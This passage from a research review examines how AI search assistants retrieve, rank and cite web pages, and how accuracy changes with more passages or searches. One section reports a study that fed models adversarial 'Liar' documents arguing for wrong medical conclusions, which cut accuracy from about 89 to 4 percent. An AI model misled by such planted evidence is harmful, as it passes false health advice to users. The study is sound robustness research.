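Search Engine Land attributes shallow reading in ChatGPT to cost. Free answers have to arrive within seconds and usually bring in no money, so ChatGPT relies on an index OpenAI already owns and opens no pages. Paying users wait longer and get Google's results and some opened pages. This is an outsider's inference, but it fits how reading depth varies by account and mode. The sudden narrowing in the paid thinking mode in late July also looks like a changed setting, although an unannounced model update could have had the same effect.

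If cost is the reason, the main expense is probably processing the text rather than fetching the pages, since OpenAI already stores copies of many of them. The titles and snippets in a typical instant answer come to about 700 tokens, assuming four characters per token. Opening six average web pages would add about twenty times as many tokens and require extra steps while the user waits.

A model can also stop early even when it could continue. In July, ChatGPT could open pages in thinking mode but opened none in 69 percent of answers. GPT-5 likewise used only a small part of its allowance in Shah and Ozgur's artificial web.

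Amani and colleagues swapped the instructions on when to search between OpenAI models, to try to separate the model's effect from that of its provider's instructions. With their own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 of 1,000 prompts and GPT-5.3 on 140. With the instructions swapped, o4-mini searched on 478 and GPT-5.3 on 169. Most of the difference therefore came from the models. The experiment measured only whether the models searched, so the result may not apply to opening pages. Providers also train the models, so a tendency to stop early could itself reflect a provider's decision about cost.

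In instant mode, the model receives search text totaling less than a third the length of an average web page. Even 100 thinking-mode results total only about 5,000 tokens, or two pages. Recent models can find a fact among 20 documents almost regardless of its position, so an inability to use more text is a poor explanation for how little instant mode provides.

Weighing many conflicting pages is harder. Singha Roy and colleagues measured how often a report's main claims were stronger than its cited documents justified. Gemini Deep Research drew on two to five times as many documents as the GPT-5.6 agents and did worst, materially overstating 85 to 93 percent of its claims. But within each system, reports that cited more documents were barely worse, so the number of documents may not be the cause.

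Experiments could tell these explanations apart by testing a model on questions it gets wrong when it reads only snippets. Researchers would first raise only the same model's allowance of time, tokens and page opens. If it then read more, the allowance had been limiting it. If it still stopped early, they would instruct it to open more pages, and better answers would mean that it had been stopping too soon. If the answers did not improve, they would add the page with the deciding evidence to its input. A model that still answered incorrectly would have trouble using the text, while one that now answered correctly had probably failed to find or open the page.

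Providers could learn much of this by logging whether each search ended because it reached a limit, a page failed to load, or the model began its answer. RESONEO's captures show which pages ChatGPT did not open, but not why.

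## How citation falls with rank, and whose ranking it is

An assistant that retrieves dozens of pages usually cites only a few of them. Researchers need the full ranked list of retrieved pages to find out whether the cited ones come from the top, but most answers show only links to the cited pages.

Chen and Koudas got the list from OpenAI's developer interface. Between June and September 2026 they had collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Most questions were about home internet in the United States, and the rest were about software that helps architecture and engineering firms write proposals. The answers contained 468,037 citations but no record of the pages the models had retrieved but not cited. The researchers therefore put the 651 home-internet questions to GPT-5.4 nano again, 13 times over 11 days, and recorded its queries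 and the ranked results it received.

### Citation rates by rank

In this replay, one search call typically sent about four queries and returned their results pooled and reordered in a single list. A page's rank is its place in that list. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages at rank 1, 12.2 percent of those at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5 percent of those at ranks 11 to 20. Citation rates fell similarly for the software questions, from 57.1 percent at rank 1 to 8.3 percent at ranks 11 to 20.

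At the home-internet rates, the ten pages at ranks 11 to 20 supply about a third of a citation per answer in total, and the five at ranks 6 to 10 supply about 0.6. The top five must therefore supply roughly two of the three citations. Keeping only the top 10 results would have removed about one citation in eight, but it could have changed the conclusions by more or less than that.

Chen and Koudas also tested how well rank predicts which pages in a list the model cites. Their measure of fit, McFadden's R², compares two probabilities for the citations that the model actually made. L(rank) comes from a statistical model that knows each page's rank, and L(chance) treats every page in the list as equally likely:

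R² = 1 − log L(rank) / log L(chance)

The score is 0 percent if rank doesn't help predict citations and 100 percent if it predicts every citation with certainty. Rank alone scored 26.8 percent. Adding how well each page matched the question and the model's queries, along with every page feature the researchers had measured, raised the score only to 32.5 percent. A page's rank already reflects what the search system knows about the page, so rank could predict citations well even if the order of results had no effect on the model. The score therefore doesn't mean that rank causes 27 percent of citations.

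Some kinds of page were cited more or less often than their rank would suggest. At equal rank, the odds of a citation were 1.71 times as high for internet providers' own pages as for other pages. They were about a third as high for comparison pages and for Reddit threads, which the model often retrieved. Websites that the model had recommended without searching had 1.60 times the odds. Pages that came up in several search calls had 10.8 times the odds, the largest difference. Those pages may simply be more relevant, but the result fits the idea that a fan-out of queries gives some pages several chances to reach the answer.

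The same replay helps explain why some pages on a website earn many more citations than others. How often a page appeared in the replayed searches and how often it made the top five together explained 32 percent of the differences in citation counts between pages of the same website. Features of the pages themselves, such as length, headings and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8 percent. The replay took place after the original collection and explained later citations better than earlier ones, accounting for 42 percent of the differences in the last days of the collection but only 14 percent in the first two weeks.

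### Position or relevance

To separate the effect of position from that of relevance, Chen and Koudas took eight real sources for each of 100 questions and gave the model each source's title and the three paragraphs closest to the question. They showed every set in eight orders, so each source appeared once in each position. GPT-5.4 nano cited a source in 60 percent of answers when it came first and 43 percent when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited a source in 57 to 59 percent of answers wherever it appeared.

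In the order test only the position changes, so GPT-5.4 nano's gap of 17.6 points (95 percent interval 15.1 to 20.3) must be a position effect. In the replay, a high-ranked page has that advantage plus whatever made the search system favour it. The order test shows that this second factor also affects citation, because the search system's original ranking still predicted which sources the model cited after the researchers had broken the link between rank and position. The most likely reason is that the top-ranked pages are more relevant.

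Comparing the replay with the order test suggests how much position and relevance each contribute to the fall in citation. In the replay, citation rates fell by a factor of 3.6 between rank 1 and the group that includes rank 8. In the order test, moving a source from first to eighth place lowered its rate by a factor of 1.4. Dividing the first factor by the second leaves about 2.6 for relevance and everything else. In percentage points, however, position would account for more than half of the fall, because the order test started from a higher rate. Both results are rough estimates, because the order test also used short extracts and eight sources instead of 26.

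The test rules out a large position effect for Gemini in inputs of this kind. How steeply its citations fall with rank is unknown, because Google's interface returns the sources the model used rather than a ranked list. Both models are also small, and small models have tended to be more sensitive to position in experiments with fixed documents.

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran a similar comparison on the full-size GPT-5.4. Their agent answered 129 everyday questions, using searches that each returned five pages with long extracts. It cited 85.1 percent of the pages at rank 1 and 42.8 percent of those at rank 5. The researchers then found 113 pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact, so either was a valid citation. They swapped the two pages, kept the rest of the search record identical and had the model write the answer again. The higher rank raised a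 page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, but it made no difference in a second check on separate data.

A gap of 42 points next to an effect of 8 or less suggests that, for the stronger model too, much of the fall in citation with rank comes from differences between the pages. This isn't an exact breakdown of the gap either. The pairs were a selected group of equally useful pages, and only one of the ten possible swaps in a list of five moves a page four places. The measurements are also noisy, since 15 percent of the model's decisions about whether to cite a page changed when it wrote answers again from an identical input.

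One controlled test, *What Gets Cited* (2026), found a far larger effect. It gave six models two competing sources and recorded which one the answer cited first. In every model, the odds of being cited first were more than 100 times higher for the source higher in the list. The lower source may still have been cited, because an answer that uses both sources may simply cite them in the order the model received them.

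In legal research, a result's rank may not matter at all once it is inside the cut-off. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) reports that including the correct provision in the input changed how often the model named it, but moving it from rank 5 to rank 1 did not. Without any documents, the model named the right provision 47 percent of the time, and every retrieval system in the study improved on that. A legal question with one correct provision leaves little room for preference, whereas dozens of pages can support a claim about home internet equally well.

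### Overlap with Google and Bing

All of these curves use the ranking that the model received, which users can't normally see. Someone who checks an answer by searching Google may find pages the assistant never considered. How often this happens is disputed. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, 97 percent of the pages that ChatGPT's search retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results. RESONEO ran ChatGPT's queries on Google and found a third of one pipeline's results on the first page.

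Several studies have made the same comparison for other products. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries through Google and five AI search systems in September 2025. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, used 11,500 queries in December 2025. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 AI Overviews by running trending searches for 40 days in spring 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers medical questions. Linehan (2025), in *ChatGPT May Scrape Google, but the Results Don't Match*, reports on 3,311 short keywords for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software.

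| Study | Assistant | What the study counted | Share found in Google's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | GPT-5.4 nano with search | Pages retrieved | 0.7% in the top 10, 3% in the top 50 |
| Chen and Koudas | GPT-5.4 nano with search | Websites of those pages | 51% in the top 50 |
| Chen and Koudas | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Pages cited | 5.6% in the top 10 |
| RESONEO | ChatGPT, one pipeline | Pages retrieved | About 33% on the first page |
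| Linehan | ChatGPT | Pages cited | 10% in the top 10 |
| Linehan | ChatGPT | Websites cited | 31.8% in the top 10 |
| Linehan | Perplexity | Pages cited | 65% in the top 10 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews | Pages linked | Under 50% in the top 10, under 60% in the top 100 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews | Websites linked | 47% in the top 10, 73% in the top 100 |
| Grossman and colleagues | AI Overviews | Pages linked | About 30% on the first page |
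| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews | Websites linked | 70% on the first page |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | AI Overviews, medical | Pages linked | 27% in the top 5 |

The figure for Grossman and colleagues is converted from the average Jaccard similarity they report, 0.18. Jaccard similarity is the number of pages in both lists divided by the number of different pages across the two. Each list had about nine pages, so a typical pair shared just under three.

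### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement over ChatGPT arises because it uses several search backends. RESONEO's figure of one in three covers only the results labelled "bright" in the data stream. When such a page also appeared on Google, its title matched Google's character for character nine times out of ten, including the point where Google had cut it short. Only one result in 20 was on Bing's first page. This is strong evidence that this pipeline copies Google's results. OpenAI's own index, which supplied most results in instant mode, matched neither engine. In June, a RESONEO collaborator found that Bing had supplied 93.7 percent of the results on a Team account, while a free account received none from Bing on the same day.

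Any figure for how much ChatGPT's results overlap with Google's therefore depends on the account, the mode and the questions. Even in free instant mode, ChatGPT drew about half its results for questions about live events from Google in July. The developer interface that Chen and Koudas used may rely mostly on OpenAI's index. That would explain why they found almost no overlap with Google's results, but they could not see which pipeline supplied each page.

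Query rewriting can also lower the overlap, because pages that rank for the new queries may not rank for the original question. GPT-5.4 nano kept 43 percent of the words in the user's question and added a brand the user had not named to 28 percent of its queries. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI search services with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. They found that 37 percent of all websites appeared only in the AI services' answers, and they suggest query splitting as the reason.

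Rewriting can't be the main explanation for the lowest figures, though. Chen and Koudas searched Google for the model's own rewritten queries and still found only 0.7 percent of its retrieved pages in the top 10. Linehan reports an overlap of 6.8 percent for rewritten queries and 10 percent for short keywords, although the two figures come from separate studies. How much rewriting matters for AI Overviews is unknown, because the researchers compared the links with Google's results for the original query, and outsiders can't see the queries that Google's system writes for itself. Even small changes in wording can change which sources an AI Overview links to or their order. When Grossman and colleagues made edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's", the similarity between the two lists of sources was 0.49, compared with 0.69 when they ran the same query twice. The measure, rank-biased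 overlap, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for agreement near the top.

The overlap also depends heavily on whether a study counts pages or websites. Two lists can share many websites without sharing a page, because each can pick a different article from the same site. Counting websites instead of pages triples the overlap in the data that Linehan reports, and in the replay it raises the share found in Google's top 50 from 3 to 51 percent. The table's highest figure for AI Overviews, 70 percent, is also based on websites, and on a long "first page". Xu and colleagues recorded about 32 links per search (241,710 links for 7,583 searches), whereas the other studies compared AI Overviews with about ten results or fewer, apart from the separate top-100 comparison.

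The measured overlap also depends on whether it is a share of the search results or of the citations. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports that AI Overviews cited 44 percent of Google's top five results for medical questions. By the same counts, 27 percent of the AI Overviews' citations were in the top five, because the AI Overviews had more citations than the researchers had collected search results.

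Search results also change over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the two sets of AI Overview links had a similarity of only 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for Google's ordinary results. A study that compares answers from one month with search results from another will therefore find less overlap than a same-day comparison would. This does not affect the replay, because the researchers collected the public results within one or two days. Chance has only a limited effect on the AI Overview figures, since two runs of the same query at the same time had a Jaccard similarity of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary Google results, both far above the 0.18 between the two products.

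Low overlap with Google does not by itself make a ranking unusual or worse. On 100 queries, Google and Bing had a rank-biased overlap of only 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between AI Overviews and Google. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues gave the websites in AI Overviews an average of 0.73 and those in the first-page results 0.61, though about half of the first-page links had no score. The other two audits of AI Overviews suggest that their mix of sources is worse in some respects. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews used government and educational institutions less than ordinary search did, and the medical study found more commercial health publishers and fewer academic health systems.

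Different sources may also cover many of the same ideas. Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, the AI systems mentioned 71 to 78 percent of the main ideas on a question, and the titles and snippets of Google's top ten results contained 78 percent. But the AI answers shared only 60 to 68 percent of their concepts with Google's results.

### Citations with no matching search result

The formula for weight assumes that a source must get past the cut-off to count. In the replay, all 22,315 addresses that GPT-5.4 nano cited were among the results its searches had returned, as were all 2,107 for the software questions. In RESONEO's captures from the ChatGPT app, however, 85 percent of citations in instant mode and 31 percent in thinking mode pointed to an address that appeared nowhere in the retrieved results.

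The two studies probably count different kinds of link. The app adds maps, product cards and information cards to its answers, with links from separate data feeds. A developer who calls the model receives only text with citations. RESONEO attributes some of the unmatched links to such cards. The rest look like companies' home pages, whose addresses the model may have written from memory, but RESONEO could not tell how many came from each source. Gaps in the recorded data may also explain some unmatched links. For example, the stream stopped listing opened pages among the results after 21 July.

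Researchers could settle much of this by removing the links that belong to maps and cards and checking whether the rest appear anywhere in the stream. The difference matters to users because a link from a map at least comes from a current record of the business, while a link the assistant wrote from memory is no evidence that it read the page.

Memory also affects the replayed answers, but through brand names instead of links. In 46 percent of cases where GPT-5.4 nano mentioned a brand that the user had not named, none of the cited pages named that brand. The model included brands it already associated with a question in its search queries 67 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for other brands. A small company absent from the model's memory therefore depends on search to appear in an answer, while a famous one can appear without a supporting page.

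### How much a cited page supplies

Zhang and colleagues score each cited page by an estimate of how much text it supplies to the answer. Encyclopedia pages averaged 0.21 and news sites 0.07, although the assistants cited news often. The highest-scoring quarter of pages averaged 1,943 words, and the lowest-scoring quarter averaged 170. Longer pages may give the model more to use, but they are also more likely to share a phrase with the answer by coincidence. The study did not record the pages' ranks, so it can't show whether models take more text from the top of the list.

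Copyright rules may limit how much text ChatGPT takes from a source, whatever its rank. The system prompt that RESONEO published also limited paraphrasing to 200 words per source by default. Search results from OpenAI's developer interface include a corresponding limit for each website, which was 100 words for 11 publishers with known licensing deals, including *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and 25 for some others, including the *Guardian*. A newspaper at rank 1 could therefore contribute less text than an unknown website at rank 5, although a single sentence can be enough to decide a conclusion.

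A page's layout can also change how many times an answer cites it. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote the same source either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. After they adjusted for related questions, the version with headings and lists received on average half a citation more per answer. The layout did not clearly change whether the model cited the source at all. A count of repeated links, used as a sign of influence, could therefore partly reflect formatting.

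Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89 percent of the claims. For 4.1 percent, a page contradicted the claim or the sources conflicted, and for 7.0 percent the researchers found nothing about the claim in the pages. Some of that 7.0 percent may have come from sources they did not check, because they left out social media and YouTube. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone made up about 13 percent of the citations.

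An AI answer can take its conclusion from one weak source while also citing better ones. In December 2025, before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua had fought their boxing match, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won it. The AI Overview declared Paul the winner and cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that he had won. That post was probably the only source that affected the conclusion, which a count of citations would not show.

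The order of options and the names attached to them can also affect a recommendation. Chen and Koudas gave the models fixed descriptions of competing products and asked for a ranking. Changing the order of the products altered the ranking more than rewording the question or adding or removing a product. With the descriptions unchanged, GPT-5.4 nano ranked the internet provider Spectrum in the top three 33 percentage points less often once the researchers revealed its name, and Google Fiber 12 points more often. A measure of shared text would not detect this effect, because the model's existing associations with the companies changed how it used identical evidence.

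Rank also leaves some differences in citation unexplained. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after controlling for retrieval rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages outside the retrieved results. This could mean that Google's model is biased toward AI-written text. But outsiders can't see the list of results that the model receives, so "retrieved" presumably refers to results the researchers could collect themselves. If AI-generated pages rank higher in that list than in the public results, they would be cited more often even by a model without that bias.

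## Experiments that give the model more passages

Citations show which retrieved pages a model credits, but not whether a longer list would have led to a better answer. To test that, researchers raise k, the number of passages they give the model, while keeping the question, the search system and the model the same. The model does not run its own searches in these tests, so a larger k adds passages from further down the same ranking.

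### Two opposing effects

A larger k makes the input more likely to contain the needed evidence. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), raising k increased the share of questions whose evidence reached the model from 69.9 to 79.6 percent. But F1, which scores how many words an answer shares with the correct one, did not rise steadily as k increased.

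This is probably because a larger k also lengthens the input and lets in more distracting passages. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute these passages to the fact that no real search system is perfect.

A simple formula combines the two effects:

accuracy = E × A + (1 − E) × M

E is the chance that the evidence is among the k passages, A is the model's accuracy when it is there, and M is its accuracy when it is not, from memory or a lucky guess. Raising k increases E and tends to lower A. The table compares a strong search system with a weak one, using invented numbers and setting M at 30 percent:

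| Passages | Strong: E | Strong: A | Strong: accuracy | Weak: E | Weak: A | Weak: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 88% | 74% | 50% | 88% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 84% | 76% | 63% | 86% | 65% |
| 40 | 90% | 78% | 73% | 73% | 84% | 69% |

The strong system usually finds the evidence within the first few passages, so a longer list adds mostly distractors, and accuracy peaks at 20 passages. The weak system gains more from a longer list because it is still finding missing evidence at 40, but it performs worse throughout.

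### Where accuracy peaks

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on Natural Questions. Their stronger retriever, e5, which compares meanings, had a relevant passage in its top 40 results for 90 percent of questions, compared with 73 percent for BM25, which matches keywords. As the researchers added passages from e5, every model's accuracy rose at first and then either fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy generally kept rising or fell slightly. The pattern was the same on PopQA, which has more obscure questions.

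Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of distractors from that of finding more evidence. They gave three models one passage with the answer and a growing number without it. The extra passages came from e5, BM25 or a third retriever, Contriever, or were chosen at random. Accuracy generally fell as the number grew, and e5's passages reduced it more than BM25's. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with random passages but not with related ones that lacked the answer, so input length was not the main problem for that model.

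Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran a later and larger test in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between 5 and 100 Wikipedia paragraphs for each of 1,500 questions. For most of the models, accuracy generally increased with the number of paragraphs. The researchers advise adding documents up to the model's input limit if the budget allows.

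The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cao and colleagues averaged their summary scores over BM25 and the stronger BGE, which could hide a peak that only BGE produced. Their paragraphs may also have been shorter than the passages Jin and colleagues used, which were about 200 tokens each. Several of the models Cao and colleagues tested were also newer or larger.

Smaller studies found the peak in very different places. *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) looked at longer answers to biomedical and general questions. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) used two specialist scientific collections, and *AuthTrace* (2026) used collections of texts by a single author. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared ColBERT, a strong retriever, with BM25.

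| Study | Retriever | Values of k | Where accuracy peaks or levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | e5 | Up to each model's input limit, about 40 for Gemma 2 9B | Rises, then falls or levels off |
| Jin and colleagues | BM25 | The same | Keeps rising or falls slightly |
| Cao and colleagues | BM25 and BGE | 5 to 100 | Generally rises throughout |
| Vladika and Matthes | Not compared here | Beyond 15 | Levels off or falls after 15 |
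| *Generation-Augmented Generation* | Not compared here | Several | 3 in one field, 5 in the other |
| *AuthTrace* | Not compared here | 5, 10 and 15 | Still rising at 15 |
| *A Unified Model and Document Representation* | ColBERT | Up to 5 | About 3 |
| *A Unified Model and Document Representation* | BM25 | Up to 5 | Still rising at 5 |

ColBERT and BM25 differ in the same way as e5 and BM25, but at a much smaller scale. The type of question also matters. Some questions in *AuthTrace* need evidence from several documents, so a longer list can keep supplying missing evidence. Accuracy there kept rising as the list grew, even though a growing share of the passages did not support the answer. A fixed k that suits questions about a single fact may therefore be too small for a comparison of five products.

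In one older experiment, adding random documents to the retrieved ones generally improved accuracy, which seems to contradict the idea that useless passages do harm. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated the experiment and came within one percent of the original figures. However, with Contriever as the retriever, accuracy never passed 27 percent in that set-up. The result is weak evidence for filling a current assistant's input with unrelated text.

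### The questions behind the average

Some answers can get worse even as the average improves. Cao and colleagues counted a question as stable at k documents only if the answer was at least as good as with any smaller number. All 11 models met this standard more than 80 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the model got a question right with fewer documents but wrong with more.

The researchers also calculated how accurate each model would be if it could always keep its best answer so far. Under that assumption, Mistral Large and GPT-4o gained much more from extra documents than they did in practice. Some of this gap is an artefact, because picking the best of several attempts raises accuracy even when the differences between them are random. Still, users of a real assistant get only one attempt, and they can't tell whether the longer list helped or harmed the answer to their question.

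Retrieving any documents at all can have the same effect. Mistral Large was less accurate with documents than without them. For about 14 percent of the questions, its answer was correct from memory but not with documents. Larger models generally have more correct answers to lose because they can answer more questions from memory.

### Newer models

Recent models gain a lot from the first relevant document and less from the next few. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested them on clinical questions that standard treatment guidelines don't cover, with published case reports as evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent with BGE as the retriever. The last column shows accuracy with a single report known to be the right one.

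| Model | No reports | 1 report | 3 reports | 5 reports | The right report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| o4-mini | 51.8 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 84.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 86.5 |

The first retrieved report raised accuracy by 20 to 25 points, and the next four together added 3 to 5. Even with all five, the models were 7 to 10 points less accurate than when they were given the right report. The right report may still have been missing, or the other reports may have distracted the models from it.

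*VELD-QA* (2026) separates these two explanations with questions about long documents that contain charts and other visual evidence. The researchers compared each model's accuracy when given the top three retrieved pages with its accuracy when given only the pages that contain the evidence. When the three retrieved pages included all the evidence, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the evidence pages alone. When a needed page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower.

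Missing evidence lowered these models' scores far more than distraction did. If distraction from a longer list lowered scores by another three points, the list would still make up for that loss by supplying a missing page for about one question in ten. But the researchers tested only three retrieved pages, and distraction could lower scores by more than that in a list of 50.

The older Gemini 2.5 models, by contrast, scored lower even when all the evidence was there, Flash by 26 points and Pro by 20. In 87 percent of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. A reader who checked the citation would find a relevant page and might not notice the mistake.

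*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5. Once the retrieved passages contained the relevant evidence, more text from the surrounding collection added little or nothing to accuracy. For short-answer questions, a larger k therefore helps these newer models mainly by supplying evidence they would otherwise lack.

### How many questions a test needs

Part of the disagreement about the best k may be due to chance. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) reran earlier experiments on document order and context size with current models and found that small sets of questions can hide or exaggerate an effect of order. The researchers repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes to find how many questions were needed for stable trends, then used fixed sets of that size for their other tests.

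The number of questions needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the model's answer to one question in ten changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right when k, the number of passages it is given, rises from 5 to 10. With 100 questions, the measured change in accuracy has a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 6 percentage points. With 500 questions, the margin is about 3 points. Many of the differences in accuracy between neighbouring values of k are smaller than 3 points.

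In *CARRE* (2026), a peak seen in a small test disappeared in a larger one. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain why customers might leave a company and varied the number of possible remedies (k) in its input. On 30 cases, its agreement with the reference labels was 97 percent at k = 3 and 83 percent at k = 5. On 136 cases, the figures were 76.5 and 79.4 percent. The lead for k = 5 is only four cases, so it could disappear too.

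*Lost in the Evidence?* also varied order and context size with real retrievers, whose results sometimes lack the evidence. The effects of both depended strongly on retrieval quality and the choice of model, and conclusions from idealised tests did not always hold for real retrievers. The researchers also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its limited range of topics and its reliance on language models as judges.

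### What one bad document does

Most of these tests use documents that are merely unhelpful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested documents that argue for the wrong conclusion. The researchers used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already marked web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added several kinds of misleading document written by language models. The most damaging kind, called "Liar", was written from scratch to support the wrong answer.

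The table shows how often a model reached the medically correct conclusion, in percent, when the question was neutrally worded:

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 82 | 86 | 86 |
| One helpful page | 98 | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| One harmful page | 38 | 43 | 70 | 80 |
| One "Liar" document | 4 | 3 | 19 | 31 |

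A single ordinary harmful page cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions by more than half. The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better, possibly because the models' training emphasized it more, as Amirshahi and colleagues suggest.

Adding a helpful page to a "Liar" document raised GPT-4.1's accuracy but left it far below its level with no documents. On general health questions worded in favour of the right answer, the model was correct 92.5 percent of the time with no documents and 1.7 percent with only the "Liar" document. With both, it was correct 39 percent of the time if the helpful page came first and 45 percent if it came second, so the order made little difference.

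A large majority of helpful passages did correct the answer. With eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 answered every general health question correctly when the wording was neutral or favoured the right answer. With eight "Liar" passages and two helpful ones, it answered only 4 percent correctly, even when the wording favoured the right answer. In both cases the answers followed the majority, as in the earlier example. But with eight rewritten versions of existing harmful pages, accuracy on COVID-19 was still 94 percent.

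The mixed sets give only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The larger group of passages always came first, so position changed along with the proportions. The published percentages are also consistent with totals of 23 general questions and 16 on COVID-19, so one question would change the result by 4 to 6 points.

In a final test, a ranking system selected the ten passages. More than 90 percent of its selections were documents written to mislead, and GPT-4.1 reached the correct conclusion on only 13 percent of general questions and 25 percent of those on COVID-19. But misleading documents already made up almost 80 percent of the collection before any ranking, because the researchers had added six of them for every helpful one. On the open web, a list like that would require a very large number of false pages about the same question.

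### Accuracy, coverage and verdict

A longer list of passages can correct a fact in an answer, add a missing view, or reverse the conclusion, and a single accuracy score does not distinguish these changes. If someone asks whether rent caps make housing more affordable, an assistant that reads 25 passages instead of 5 might add the argument that caps discourage building but keep the same verdict. The balance of the passages might also change enough to reverse the verdict, even if the answer includes no new argument.

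Nearly all the curves of accuracy against k come from questions with one accepted answer. They are a good guide to whether an assistant will find the date of a court ruling, but not to whether it will describe a dispute fairly.

Coverage of viewpoints needs its own measure. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of known viewpoints that the chosen passages support. Each viewpoint counts once, so a tenth passage for the same side adds nothing. In one example, the question was how respondents to the World Values Survey differ in their views of corruption, and the passages had to fit into 1,024 tokens. A standard method that favours varied passages covered three of the four viewpoints, leaving out the people who saw no corruption. Another selection of the same size covered all four.

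Raising k may not fix such a gap if the ranking keeps returning passages from the same side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that every document can be highly relevant while the set covers only one side of a controversy. Duan and colleagues also measured only the passages selected, and a model could receive all four viewpoints and still leave one out of its answer.

Researchers have measured changes of verdict on contested questions less than any other outcome. The health study recorded verdicts, but its questions have an accepted medical answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested models on biomedical questions with one correct document and one incorrect one. Adding the incorrect document after the correct one made every model less certain on average, and putting it first reduced their certainty further. But a model can become less certain without changing its answer.

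*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models one document for a claim and one against, then added more documents and recorded whether the yes-or-no decision changed. Repeating the same evidence affected decisions, but less than when the model started with no conflicting documents. Paraphrases lost their influence sooner than documents with different content. If this holds for web search, ten rewrites of one press release would influence an answer less than ten independent reports, but probably more than a single copy.

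None of these experiments measures how often a model's verdict on a contested question changes when it is given the top 5, 10, 25 and 50 results from a real search ranking in turn. Researchers would need to repeat each run several times, because a verdict can also change between runs on the same input. They would then need to judge whether the new verdict fits the evidence better, since a reversal is no improvement if the extra results merely repeat the wrong view.

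## Whether longer searches change the conclusion

An agent that searches for longer can read further down one list, and it can also write a new query around a name it has just found or open a page whose snippet looked promising. A longer search could therefore help more than a longer list of passages does. But an agent may stop long before it uses up its search budget, so tests of search budgets need to report how much the agent searched as well as how much it was allowed to.

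### Accuracy at different search limits

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, gave six models the same questions with a limit of one, two or three searches, or with no limit. Each search returned five passages from a fixed collection. They used about 500 questions from each of three sets. TriviaQA asks mostly for single facts. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA ask questions that need several facts, such as where the director of a named film was born. An agent can hardly search for the birthplace until it knows who the director is, so one search is often too few. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models:

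| Question set | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59 | 68 | 72 | 77 |
| HotpotQA | 56 | 71 | 75 | 75 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17 | 25 | 28 | 34 |

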